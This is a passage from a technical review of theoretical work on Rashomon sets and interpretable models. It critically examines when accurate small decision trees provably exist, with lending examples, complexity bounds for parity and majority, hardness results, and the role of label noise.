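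The lender can refute the assumption, though. Suppose a black box has an error of 20 percent on a very large test set, so $L(f_2^*)$ is at most about 20 percent. If the true Rashomon set contained a depth-three tree, the lowest training error among all depth-three trees would be at most 23.5 percent in 99 out of 100 samples of 10,000 records. If an exact search finds that the lowest training error is 26 percent, the lender can be fairly confident that the set contains no depth-three tree. Confirming the assumption is harder. A tree with 21 percent error is almost as accurate as this black box, but it would fall outside the set if some undiscovered complex model had an error of 10 percent.

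### Theorem 6: simple models as a random draw

Theorem 6 gets the existence of a good simple model from chance. Imagine that someone forms the simple class by drawing $|F_1|$ models at random from the complex class, before seeing any data. Let $R$ be the true Rashomon ratio. One random model misses the Rashomon set with probability $1-R$, so

$$P(\text{all } |F_1| \text{ models miss}) \le (1-R)^{|F_1|}, \qquad (1-R)^{|F_1|} \le \epsilon \iff R \ge 1-\epsilon^{1/|F_1|}.$$

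The first relation is an inequality because models are drawn without replacement, so each bad model drawn leaves fewer bad models for later draws. If the ratio reaches this threshold, the assumption of Theorem 5 holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The bound in Theorem 5 can also fail because of the random draw of the data, so it holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^2$.

Semenova and colleagues calculate that, for 99 percent confidence, a Rashomon ratio of 0.0053 percent is enough with 100,000 simple models, 0.053 percent with 10,000, and 0.53 percent with 1,000. In each case the required ratio is about $\log(1/\epsilon)/|F_1|$ with $\epsilon$ near 0.005, so the random draw must contain about 5.3 good models on average. The 2019 version gives much lower thresholds, which do not follow from its formula. However, its exact calculation for a finite class agrees with the later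 figures. In that calculation, 526 random draws are enough if 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good.

These thresholds look easy to meet because the simple models are drawn at random. Semenova and colleagues call this an artificial example, since nobody would choose a simple class this way. They defend it because it distributes the simple models fairly evenly, which "arguably" approximates how some simple classes are distributed within complex ones.

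The approximation fails badly for parity. Almost every complex model in that example was good, so a single random draw would almost certainly be in the Rashomon set, yet no small tree is. Small trees differ from random functions because they give the same prediction to large blocks of inputs.

Without the random-draw assumption, a simple model can also exist when the ratio is tiny. Suppose the label equals the first of the ten answers, with no noise. Among all $2^{1024}$ possible functions, the share within five points of this rule is less than $10^{-220}$, as it was for parity. Theorem 6 would give no reason to expect a small tree in so small a share, but a tree that uses only the first question is perfect.

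The ratios in the paper's experiments are far smaller than the percentages above. Even those that count as large there are around $10^{-39}$, measured on samples and among trees of depth seven. At that ratio, a random simple class would need about $5 \times 10^{39}$ members to contain a good model with the same confidence. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most about $2 \times 10^{24}$ full trees of depth four, which is far too few. There are about $10^{50}$ of depth five, which would be enough. Theorem 6 could therefore support a search for trees with up to 32 leaves on such data, but only if those trees were spread through the complex class like a random draw.

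### Theorem 7: simple models as a cover

Semenova and colleagues replace the random draw in Theorem 7 with two conditions they consider realistic. They also switch to the empirical Rashomon set, which people can at least investigate.

The conditions use a distance $\|f-g\|$ between models, such as the average or the largest difference between their predictions. The loss is $K$-Lipschitz if changing a model by a distance $d$ never changes the loss on any case by more than $Kd$. For example, suppose models predict a probability of default, the loss is the squared difference from the outcome, and the distance is the largest difference between predictions. Then $K$ is 2, so if two models' probabilities never differ by more than 0.01, their losses never differ by more than 0.02.

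The other condition is that the simple class covers the Rashomon set, meaning that every model in $\hat R_{\text{set}}(F_2,\theta)$ has a simple model within distance $\delta$. The conclusion is that the Rashomon set contains at least

$$B = \mathcal{B}\big(\hat R_{\text{set}}(F_2,\theta),\, 2\delta\big)$$

different simple models. Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the packing number, the largest number of models one can pick from the set so that every two are more than $2\delta$ apart.

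The proof in the appendix starts with $B$ models $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_B$ from the Rashomon set, every two of which are more than $2\delta$ apart. By the cover condition, each $\xi_i$ has a simple model $\bar f_i$ within $\delta$. No two of the $\xi_i$ can share a simple model, because both would be within $\delta$ of it and therefore at most $2\delta$ apart. So there are $B$ different simple models.

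The proof then concludes that these simple models belong to the Rashomon set, but it does not derive this. The Lipschitz condition gives only

$$\hat L(\bar f_i) \le \hat L(\xi_i) + K\delta \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta + K\delta.$$

Each simple model therefore belongs to the Rashomon set with the larger tolerance $\theta+K\delta$, and it may lie outside the set with tolerance $\theta$.

A small example shows that the printed statement can be false. Suppose the complex class contains only two models, the lender's boosted trees, which misclassify 20.4 percent of the borrowers, and a small tree, which misclassifies 21.4 percent and differs from the boosted trees on 2 percent. The small tree is the only simple model. At a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon set contains only the boosted trees, so its packing number is 1. The cover condition holds with $\delta$ at 2 percent, and some finite $K$ always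 exists because there are only two models. The theorem then implies that the small tree is in the Rashomon set, but its error is one percentage point too high for that.

Widening the tolerance in the conclusion to $\theta+K\delta$ easily repairs the gap, as does keeping $\theta$ and using the packing number of the smaller set with tolerance $\theta-K\delta$. Semenova and colleagues may have intended a stronger condition, because they introduce the theorem by requiring a Rashomon set large enough to include balls of functions. If the whole ball of radius $\delta$ around each $\xi_i$ lay inside the set, the simple model in that ball would too, but a packing only requires the centres to be in the set.

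The Lipschitz condition is also strict, because it limits the change in loss on every case. If the loss counts mistakes and the distance is the share of borrowers on whom two models disagree, the condition fails badly. Two models that disagree on one borrower in 1,000 are very close, but on that borrower one has a loss of 1 and the other 0, so $K$ must be at least 1,000. Using the largest difference between predictions as the distance doesn't help, because any two different yes-or-no models are then at distance 1. But the argument only requires average losses to be close. If the distance is the share of the sample on which two models disagree, their error rates differ by at most that share, so the repaired theorem works with $K=1$.

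### What the cover condition rules out

Theorem 7 has a second part about performance on new cases. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the simple models satisfy

$$|L(\bar f_i) - \hat L(\bar f_i)| \le 2K R_n(F_1) + b\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\epsilon)}{2n}},$$

where $R_n(F_1)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple class, a measure of how well its models can match random coin flips on $n$ cases. This is a standard result and applies to every simple model, whether or not it is in the Rashomon set.

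The 2019 version has a further theorem that extends the guarantee to the complex models. Under the same cover and smoothness conditions, every model in the empirical Rashomon set has a gap between true and training loss of at most

$$2K\big(\delta + R_n(F_1)\big) + b\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\epsilon)}{2n}}.$$

This holds because one can go from a complex model to its simple neighbour and back, changing the loss by at most $K\delta$ each way. The paper presents this as good news, because it means that even the complex models in the set do not overfit much.

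Theorem 7 also shows how restrictive the cover condition is. Suppose the complex class includes the look-up model, and that model is wrong about 30 percent of new borrowers. It makes no training errors, so it must be in the empirical Rashomon set. Ignoring the allowance for chance, $2K(\delta+R_n(F_1))$ must then be at least 0.3, so either the cover is coarse or the supposedly simple class can itself overfit. The cover condition with a small $\delta$ therefore fails for any complex class that can memorize the sample, as large forests and neural networks often can. Theorem 7 is useful only when the complex class is restricted enough to prevent serious overfitting.

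### How much work the size of the set does

The cover condition already gives a good simple model without a large Rashomon set. This is this report's own analysis and not a claim of the paper. Take $\hat f_2$, the complex model with the lowest training loss. It belongs to the Rashomon set at every tolerance, so it has a simple model $f_1$ within $\delta$, and the Lipschitz condition gives

$$\hat L(f_1) \le \hat L(\hat f_2) + K\delta.$$

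The right-hand side does not depend on the size of the Rashomon set. A small tree that disagrees with the lender's boosted trees on 1 percent of borrowers has an error of at most 21.4 percent, even if no other model is nearly as accurate as the boosted trees.

Semenova and her co-authors evidently knew something close to this, because the 2019 version mentions an additional theorem, based on approximation and Lipschitz continuity, on the existence of one simpler model. But they write in summary that, under natural conditions, a large Rashomon set implies that a simple and accurate model exists. This is misleading, because the natural conditions alone imply that such a model exists.

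A large Rashomon set increases the number of simple models. Suppose the lender's Rashomon set at a tolerance of two points contains 50 models, and every two of them disagree on more than 2 percent of borrowers. If small trees cover the set to within 1 percent, there are at least 50 different small trees with an error of at most 23.4 percent. Having more trees to choose from helps a lender who also wants one that never raises the predicted risk when income rises, or one that avoids a feature the law forbids. This benefit is different from the one in the Rashomon set argument.

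A large Rashomon set can also help if it is wide, meaning that it contains every complex model within some large distance $r$ of a central model. Any simple model within $r of the centre is then in the set, so the cover need only be as fine as $r$. The Lipschitz condition guarantees a radius of $\theta/K$ around the best model, but the actual radius can be larger. In the parity example with 20 percent label noise, a tolerance of five points gave a radius of 8.3 percent of inputs instead of 5. A coarser cover, and so perhaps a simpler class, would then be enough. This seems to me the best way to make the size of the set matter, but it requires a large radius, which the Rashomon ratio does not measure.

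Theorem 6 depends on the size of the Rashomon set, but its assumption about simple models is unrealistic. Theorem 7 makes a more realistic assumption, but then the proof that a simple, accurate model exists doesn't need the size of the set. Defenders of the argument need a theorem in which only some complex models have simple neighbours, and a larger set is more likely to include one of those complex models. Such a theorem would have to describe how those models are distributed, which nobody knows for real data.

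### How many leaves a cover needs

Theorem 7 applies only if readable models can cover the good complex ones. Rudin and colleagues (2024) defend this assumption by arguing that shallow decision trees can cover deeper ones. That claim is reasonable for many tabular datasets, but it is not true of trees in general.

For example, a tree of depth seven with 128 leaves computes parity on seven yes-or-no features perfectly. If all inputs are equally likely, then by the same counting as for ten features, a tree that differs from parity on at most 5 percent of them needs at least 116 leaves. So covering all depth-seven trees to within 5 percent takes trees almost as large as the originals.

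Theorem 7 only requires a cover of the Rashomon set, however, and real records are rarely spread evenly. Suppose a good tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, but 95 percent of the borrowers fall into eight of them. Keeping only the questions that lead to those eight leaves, and putting an arbitrary prediction wherever a branch is cut off, gives a smaller tree that agrees with the original on at least 95 percent of borrowers. It has between 12 and 40 leaves, depending on how many questions the eight paths share. A tree with 12 leaves is readable, but it is doubtful that one with 40 is, so even in this favourable case the data determine whether the smaller tree is readable.

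For other complex classes, Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory. Two concern piecewise constant functions, which divide the inputs into pieces and give one prediction per piece, as a decision tree does. One result is that $N$ constants can approximate any function with values between $m$ and $M$ to within $(M-m)/2N$. For predicted probabilities, ten constants would then give an error of at most 0.05. A decision tree with ten leaves may not achieve this, because for an arbitrary function the result holds only if the pieces can have any shape, for example "all borrowers whose predicted risk is between 20 and 30 percent". Such a piece can be as complicated to describe as the original model. Parity, for example, has just two pieces, the odd inputs and the even ones.

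The other result uses a fixed partition, which is closer to the boxes that a tree's leaves form. For functions of $d$ features that vary smoothly, the error is at most

$$\delta = C N^{-1/d}\,|f|,$$

where $|f|$ measures how steeply the function varies and $C$ is a constant. To halve the error, one must multiply the number of pieces by $2^d$. If $C|f|$ equals 1, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 pieces with three features and ten billion with ten features. This is only an upper bound, and a tree that adapts its splits to one particular function may need far fewer leaves. But it does mean that citing general approximation theory isn't enough to show that a small tree is close to a good black box with ten inputs.

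The remaining option is to check the cover condition on the data. The 2019 version states that this condition can be verified for certain function classes, but that most of its conditions are not simple to verify in practice. To prove existence, it is enough to check the condition for the best complex model, and the obvious way is to find a small tree that closely imitates that model. But that tree would already be an accurate simple model, so the theorem would not be needed to show that one exists.

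### Infinite classes

Theorems 5 and 6 assume finite classes, which excludes logistic regression and every other model with real-valued coefficients. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, remove this restriction. In their version of Theorem 5, the upper bound stays the same and the allowance on the left becomes

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(d_{VC}\left(\ln\frac{2n}{d_{VC}}+1\right)-\ln\frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)},$$

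where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension of the simple class. For yes-or-no rules that compare a weighted sum of three features with a cut-off, the VC dimension is 4. At 99 percent confidence, the allowance is then 18.7 percentage points with 1,000 records and 2.3 points with 100,000. The assumption is still that the true Rashomon set contains a simple model.

They extend Theorem 6 by giving the complex class a probability measure, a rule for drawing models at random from it. The Rashomon ratio becomes the probability that one such draw is good, and the formula for the required number of draws is the same as before:

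$$|F_1| > \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln(1-R)}.$$

In one example, the data form two bell-shaped groups along a line, with their centres five standard deviations apart. About 58 percent of random linear rules are within five points of the best one. Allowing for error in that estimate, seven random rules have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of these. The lowest Rashomon ratio over all distances between the groups falls from about 0.36 with one feature to 0.18 with two and close to zero with ten.

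Another example is a neural network with four hidden units that separates two species of iris. Coupkova and Boutin can guarantee only a ratio of about $5\times 10^{-9}$ on the sample, so they need about 460 million random networks for a 90 percent chance of including a good one. Their bound on the ratio is loose, so the number of networks actually needed may be much smaller.

None of this makes the random-draw assumption more plausible for interpretable models. A random collection of neural networks is smaller than the full class, but its networks are just as hard to interpret. Coupkova and Boutin write that they aim to show that a large ratio allows less training, not that simple models exist. They also point out that the probability measure is largely arbitrary and can be chosen to increase the ratio. For an infinite class, then, a claim that the Rashomon ratio is large means little without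 a stated measure and a reason it suits the problem.

### Recovering the true set from a sample

All these results leave a gap between the empirical Rashomon set and the true one. The 2019 version bridges it for one fixed model at a time. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) bridges it for all models in a finite class at once. The paper needs this theorem to measure feature importance when the data omit other relevant features, but notes that it is useful more widely.

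They define a good model by a fixed loss threshold $t$ and not by its distance from the best model. Let $R(t)$ be the set of models with a true loss of at most $t$, and $\hat R(t)$ the set with a training loss of at most $t$. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and the method uses no penalty for size, their result is that

$$P\big(R(t) \subseteq \hat R(t+s)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\epsilon)}{2n}},$$

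where $C$ is any number at least as large as the number of models in $R(t)$. The size of the whole class is always a safe choice. For the 2.6 billion depth-three trees at 99 percent confidence, $s$ is 11.5 points with 1,000 records and 1.1 points with 100,000. If the lender knew that at most 1,000 trees were truly good, the second figure would fall to 0.8. Donnelly and colleagues suggest estimating that number on a separate part of the data, which gives a guarantee only as samples become large.

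The theorem also allows for a penalty on model size, because existing algorithms for computing Rashomon sets require one. The threshold must then rise by the largest penalty that any model in the class can receive. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a maximum of eight leaves, it rises by eight percentage points. With 100,000 records and a threshold of 22 percent, the widened set would even include the rule that predicts everyone repays.

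A set that includes every good model may include bad ones too. Donnelly and colleagues add a second inclusion to address this, according to which the same widened set $\hat R(t+s)$ lies inside $R(t)$ with high probability. As printed, this seems too strong. A model with a true loss of $t+s/2$ is not in $R(t)$, but its training loss is more likely than not to be below $t+s$, so it will usually be in the widened set. In a fixed finite class with no penalty, $s$ eventually becomes too small for any model to fall in the gap, so the two sets do converge. For a given sample, the same method of proof supports a weaker statement, that a narrowed empirical set lies inside the true one:

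$$\hat R(t-s) \subseteq R(t) \subseteq \hat R(t+s),$$

with each inclusion holding with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when $C$ is the size of the class.

Training error brackets the true set of good small trees, which nobody can observe directly. With 100,000 records and a threshold of 22 percent, any depth-three tree with a training error of at most 20.9 percent is truly good, and any above 23.1 percent is not. The lender can set the threshold by adding a tolerance to the test error of the best available black box. Finding a tree below the lower limit then proves, with high confidence, that an accurate simple model exists for this problem. The proof doesn't need a random draw or a cover, but the lender has to search for the tree.

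## Results that limit what can be proved

A general proof would need an upper bound, known in advance, on the size of the smallest decision tree that closely approximates an accurate black box. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) shows when such a bound exists.

### Three possibilities for trees

They start with a concept $c$, a rule that gives every input a fixed yes-or-no label. It could be a trained neural network. They also fix a base class of simple questions that a tree may ask at its splits, and a distribution $P$ that describes how often each input occurs. The smallest depth that brings the disagreement with $c$ down to $\varepsilon$ is

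$$\operatorname{depth}(\varepsilon \mid P) = \min\{\operatorname{depth}(T) : P(T(x) \ne c(x)) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $T$ ranges over trees built from the base class. They call the trees that meet this limit the $\varepsilon$-Rashomon set, although the limit concerns closeness to $c$ and not accuracy on noisy outcomes.

A concept is approximable if this depth is finite for every distribution and every positive $\varepsilon$. If the base class has a finite VC dimension, exactly one of these statements is true:

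1. The concept is not approximable.
2. The concept is approximable, but no function of $\varepsilon$ alone limits the depth for all distributions, even if the limit only has to hold for small enough $\varepsilon$.
3. A single constant depth is enough for every distribution and every $\varepsilon$.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate these possibilities with a disc. For example, a shop might deliver to every address within 10 kilometres, and the concept would be whether an address qualifies for delivery.

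If the tree can split only on longitude, the concept is not approximable. Suppose half the customers live next to the shop and half live 20 kilometres due north of it. Every such tree gives both groups the same answer, so it is wrong for half the customers.

If each split in the tree can test which side of any straight line an address is on, the concept is approximable, but there is no limit to the depth the tree may need. Suppose customers live all the way round the boundary, half of them 100 metres inside it and half 100 metres outside. A polygon needs 16 sides to separate the two groups. If the customers live one metre from the boundary instead, it needs 158 sides.

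If nobody lives between 10 and 11 kilometres from the shop, a tree of constant depth is enough. The outline of an octagon fits within that empty ring, and a tree that checks the octagon's eight sides in turn classifies every customer correctly, however the customers are distributed.

### Why a weak guarantee is enough

Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two possibilities, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the error shrinks. The proof uses boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth $d$ has an error of at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, slightly better than a coin flip. The argument then has four steps.

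1. Imagine a game in which one player picks an input from a finite set and the other picks a tree of depth $d$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a lottery over trees that is wrong with probability at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ on every input in the set.
2. Because the VC dimension is finite, some fixed number $r$ of trees can represent the lottery so closely that their majority vote is right on every input in the set.
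3. Hanging a copy of the second tree from each leaf of the first, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree of depth $rd$.
4. If the finite set is a large enough sample from $P$, this tree's error under $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

Neither $r$ nor $d$ depends on $\varepsilon$ or $P$, so the depth is constant. If the weak guarantee fails, for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth fail. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions into one for which any proposed limit fails.

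But a constant depth is not necessarily a readable one. For base classes of any VC dimension, they also prove that

$$\operatorname{depth}(\varepsilon\mid P) \le \frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If trees of depth three always achieve an error of 40 percent, then trees of depth about 345 are guaranteed to achieve an error of 5 percent. For a table with ten yes-or-no features, the classification is trivial, because a tree that tests all ten features can match any concept. The constant-depth case then includes even the parity function, the odd-or-even rule that small trees cannot capture.

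### Noisy data and a single distribution

The theorem assumes that each input has one correct label. If outcomes are noisy, $c$ can be the rule that always predicts the likelier outcome, since no model has a lower error rate. A tree that disagrees with $c$ on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs then has an error rate at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of $c$, so positive results carry over to noisy data.

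Negative results about approximating the best rule $c$ don't carry over to noisy labels. Suppose half of all borrowers each have a 49 percent chance of defaulting. A tree that contradicts $c$ about all of them disagrees with it on half the inputs but makes only one more mistake per 100 borrowers. Small trees may therefore be nearly as accurate as the best rule even if they can't approximate it. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) covers noisy labels, but its classification concerns how fast the error can fall as records accumulate, not how large a model must be.

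The theorem also quantifies over all distributions, whereas a lender or a shop faces only one. If the shop's customers are spread evenly over a square 40 kilometres wide, the octagon misclassifies only 1.1 percent of them, even without an empty ring. If they all live along an east-west road, two questions about longitude are enough to classify them. So a negative result for all distributions does not rule out a small tree for the one that the lender or shop faces.

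### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has marked some models in the complex class $F_2$ as interpretable. The marked models form the simple class $F_1$. The marking may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training sample.

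Let $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ be the models with the lowest training error in each class, and let $L^*(F)$ be the lowest true risk in a class $F$. The cost of insisting on an interpretable model is

$$L(\hat f_1)-L(\hat f_2) = \big[L^*(F_1)-L^*(F_2)\big] + \big[E_1 - E_2\big], \qquad E_i = L(\hat f_i)-L^*(F_i).$$

The first bracket is the increase in approximation error. It is never negative, because the best interpretable model is also in the complex class. $E_i$ is the estimation error, the loss from choosing a model using a finite sample. It is often smaller in the simple class, which is harder to overfit.

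Suppose the best possible black box misclassifies 20 percent of borrowers and the best possible small tree misclassifies 21 percent.

| Records | Error of the black box chosen | Error of the tree chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 3 = 23% | 21 + 1 = 22% |
| 100,000 | 20 + 0.3 = 20.3% | 21 + 0.1 = 21.1% |

Restricting the model to small trees improves accuracy when there are few records but reduces it when there are many. If the best small tree also had an error of 20 percent, the restriction would not reduce accuracy at either sample size.

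A simple class does not always have the smaller estimation error. If a class of capacity $C$ contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink like $C/n$, but otherwise it typically shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$. With 100,000 records and constants ignored, a class of capacity 1,000 that contains a nearly perfect model and a class of capacity 10 that does not both have an estimation error of about one percentage point.

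Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur. Any proof must therefore assume more than that interpretable models are a subset of all models. The Rashomon set argument is that the first bracket is usually small. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adopts the same framework and describes the opposite case, in which the trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

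The ban on using the training sample to define interpretability also matters in practice, because the definition changes with the data if analysts revise the features after studying a fitted model, as Rudin recommends. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

### How large a tree has to be for majority

Majority is a much more natural rule than parity. Suppose a borrower's record lists eleven warning signs as present or absent, and a model predicts default if at least six are present. A tree that reproduces this model exactly needs 924 leaves. For a borrower with exactly six signs, the tree can predict default only after checking all six, so no two such borrowers can share a leaf. There are 462 ways to have exactly six signs, and by symmetry the borrowers with exactly five need another 462 leaves. With 21 signs and the same majority rule, the tree needs 705,432 leaves.

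A tree that is allowed some error can still need hundreds of leaves. Suppose all 2,048 combinations of the eleven signs are equally likely, and the tree may misclassify 5 percent of them, or 102. The best way to shrink the tree is to stop asking questions when one more answer could settle the prediction. For example, after five signs have turned up in five questions, only one of the 64 remaining combinations leads to "no default". Predicting default at that point saves six leaves and adds one mistake. Using all 102 mistakes as efficiently as possible still leaves 562 leaves.

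Small trees can partly predict majority, though not parity. A tree that uses any three signs and predicts their majority is wrong 31 percent of the time, which is much better than a coin flip but far less accurate than the full rule.

The required size also keeps growing with the number of signs. Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, considers rules that are met when every condition in at least one of several lists holds. For any fixed error rate below one half, such a rule needs a size of at least $\exp(c\sqrt n)$ for $n$ signs, where $c$ is a positive constant. Any tree can be rewritten as such a rule, with one list for each leaf that predicts default, so the same growth applies to trees.

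On evenly spread inputs, the ball of radius 5 percent around the eleven-sign rule contains no tree with fewer than 562 leaves. This result bears directly on Rudin's assumption that each ball of complex models generally contains a simpler one.

However, it does contain a very simple scoring system that gives one point per sign and predicts default at six points, which anyone can apply in seconds. The lower bound therefore applies to trees, not to interpretable models in general. Giving trees more powerful tests helps only if the tests suit the rule. *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) studies trees that can test whether an odd number of signs in any chosen group is present. Such a tree computes parity with one test, but for majority it needs a depth of at least $(n-1)/2$, which is ten for 21 signs.

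### Hard to find even when it exists

A theorem can prove that a model exists without showing how to find it. Suppose one borrower with no warning signs repaid, and many borrowers with a few signs each defaulted. A lender wants the smallest decision tree that classifies all of them correctly. The path followed by the borrower who repaid must test at least one sign that each defaulter has, because otherwise that defaulter would follow the same path and get the same prediction. The smallest tree therefore takes the smallest set of signs that includes at least one from every defaulter and tests them one at a time.

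The set cover problem is to find the smallest collection of given sets that together contain every element. It is NP-hard, and no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) uses a link between small decision trees and small set covers.

*Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that the problem remains NP-hard even when the algorithm can request the label of any input, as a lender can by querying a black box about imaginary borrowers. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness to finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest size.

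Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which a readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one but takes more computing time to find. The readable models are rules that predict default if at least one of three lists of conditions is fully met. Even if a perfect rule of this kind exists, no efficient algorithm can reliably find one, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. But the same rule can also be written as a long list of requirements, each of the form "$u$ or $v$ or $w$". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 40 possible conditions and so $40^3 = 64{,}000$ possible requirements. An algorithm can start with all of them and quickly delete each one that some actual defaulter violates. The resulting model makes no errors on the training data, but it may contain thousands of requirements.

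Noise can make the search harder. Without noise, a single list of conditions is easy to learn with the same deletion method. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), an efficient algorithm that found nearly the best single list despite arbitrary label errors would also solve the much harder problem of learning rules with many alternative lists.

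All of these results concern the worst case as problems grow. If tree depth is fixed at three, the number of trees grows only as a power of the number of features, so a computer can in principle check them all. Algorithms also do well on many real datasets, such as the FICO data, for which one found a seven-leaf tree in seconds. They often need more computing than ordinary tree methods, and in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), an algorithm for sparse trees called GOSDT took up to 100 times as long. NP-hardness therefore means that a proof that a model exists may not lead to finding it, but a search can still succeed.

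### What no-free-lunch theorems show

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no kind of model can be best in general. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with a small example, adapted here to lending. Suppose three yes-or-no features divide borrowers into eight types, each with a fixed outcome, and the lender has seen six of the types. The two unseen types can have four combinations of outcomes. Whatever a method predicts for these two types, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two combinations, and neither right in the fourth. Averaged over all four, every method is wrong half the time.

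Nobody can prove that small trees predict better or worse than random forests when every possible labelling counts equally, because both then have the same average accuracy. This result is not evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to weighting the labellings equally, which they say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

In another version of the theorem, every learning method has some task on which it does badly while another method is perfect. Parity is such a task for any method that returns only small trees. But the theorem also applies to neural networks, so it doesn't favour black boxes.

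Counting arguments show how bad the typical labelling is for simple models. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, compares the small number of short descriptions with the enormous number of functions. For nearly every function of 20 yes-or-no answers, this reasoning implies that no model with a description shorter than about 189,000 bits, or roughly eight pages of text, matches the function on more than three-quarters of inputs. (Rao states the result for descriptions of up to about a million bits, but the proof only works for about 18 percent of that length.)

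Black boxes do no better on such functions unless they memorize the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that with random labels and enough data, no model of bounded size does appreciably better than guessing. They also show that real data are very different. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, they used trained neural networks to compress the labels to well below their original size, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

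This removes one reason for pessimism about simple models, but it is not enough to support the Rashomon set argument. Labels that follow parity or majority are highly compressible, because a short computer program can compute either rule, yet neither rule has a small tree. Proving that lending data have accurate small trees therefore requires knowing more than that the data have structure.

### What remains provable

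Recent theoretical work has mostly changed the class of models or the definition of interpretability. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) calls a model interpretable if at most $k$ conditions are enough to explain each decision. Trees of depth $k$ qualify, and so does a new family called nested $k$-DNFs. In experiments, nested $k$-DNFs were about as accurate as CART trees of depth $k$. Whether some broader family would be more accurate than trees is an open question.

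Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claims that the trade-off is an artefact of model design, because a model can satisfy certain "interpretability symmetries" and still represent any function. His claim is compatible with the lower bound for majority, since his definition does not limit the number of leaves. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) lets a tree pass some inputs to a black box, so not every case is explained. On a dataset of bird photographs, a tree of depth eight matched the accuracy of a network-based model and gave sufficient explanations for 57 percent of the data. A theorem about such trees could guarantee readable decisions for a stated share of cases.

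Theorems about a specific class and a specific kind of distribution also remain possible, and some have conditions that people can check. Suppose every borrower in the eleven-sign model has either at most two signs or at least nine. A tree can test any five signs and predict whatever the majority of them indicate. At most two of a borrower's eleven answers differ from the rest, so at least three of the five agree with the full rule. This tree has 20 leaves and always agrees with the model, whereas a tree needed 562 leaves for 95 percent agreement when borrowers were evenly spread.

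A lender can check this condition without searching for a tree. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers has between three and eight signs, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.3 percent of all borrowers from the same source do. The 20-leaf tree's error is then at most 0.3 percentage points above the model's, even if the outcomes are noisy.

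## Why noisy data may produce large Rashomon sets

The existence theorems rely on some property of the data that makes accurate simple models likely, and a lender would want to know whether its data has that property before searching for such a model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that label noise, or randomness in the outcomes, is such a property. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one of them lost a job, or because a clerk recorded a payment wrongly. The argument has four steps.

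1. Label noise raises the variance of a model's loss.
2. Higher variance makes models generalize worse, so their error on new cases exceeds their training error by more.
3. An analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler hypothesis space.
4. The simpler space has a larger Rashomon ratio.

They then rely on the 2022 paper, in which a large ratio makes it more likely that an even simpler model performs well. They claim only to show that each step is reasonable in some natural setting, not to prove the steps for every dataset.

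### Noise raises the variance of the loss

Suppose chance flips each label with probability $\rho$, which is less than one half. A model with an error rate of $L(f)$ on the original labels then has the error rate

$$L_\rho(f) = (1-\rho)L(f) + \rho\,(1-L(f)) = (1-2\rho)L(f)+\rho.$$

The loss on each case is 0 or 1, so its variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate. Theorem 2 of the 2023 paper is that this variance rises with $\rho$. For example, a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance flips 20 percent of the labels, its error rate becomes 26 percent and its variance 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192. (A model that is wrong exactly half the time is an exception, because its variance is already 0.25, the maximum.)

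Semenova and colleagues prove similar results for noise that affects some groups more than others, and for "margin noise", in which two bell-shaped groups of cases move closer together. The proofs are sound, but for a loss that counts mistakes, "higher variance" only means an error rate closer to 50 percent. A credit model with 27 percent errors already has a variance of 0.197, and the maximum is 0.25, so further noise can't raise it much.

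### Higher variance may worsen generalization

For the second step, they prove a bound on how far a model's true error can exceed its training error. If the hypothesis space is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}.$$

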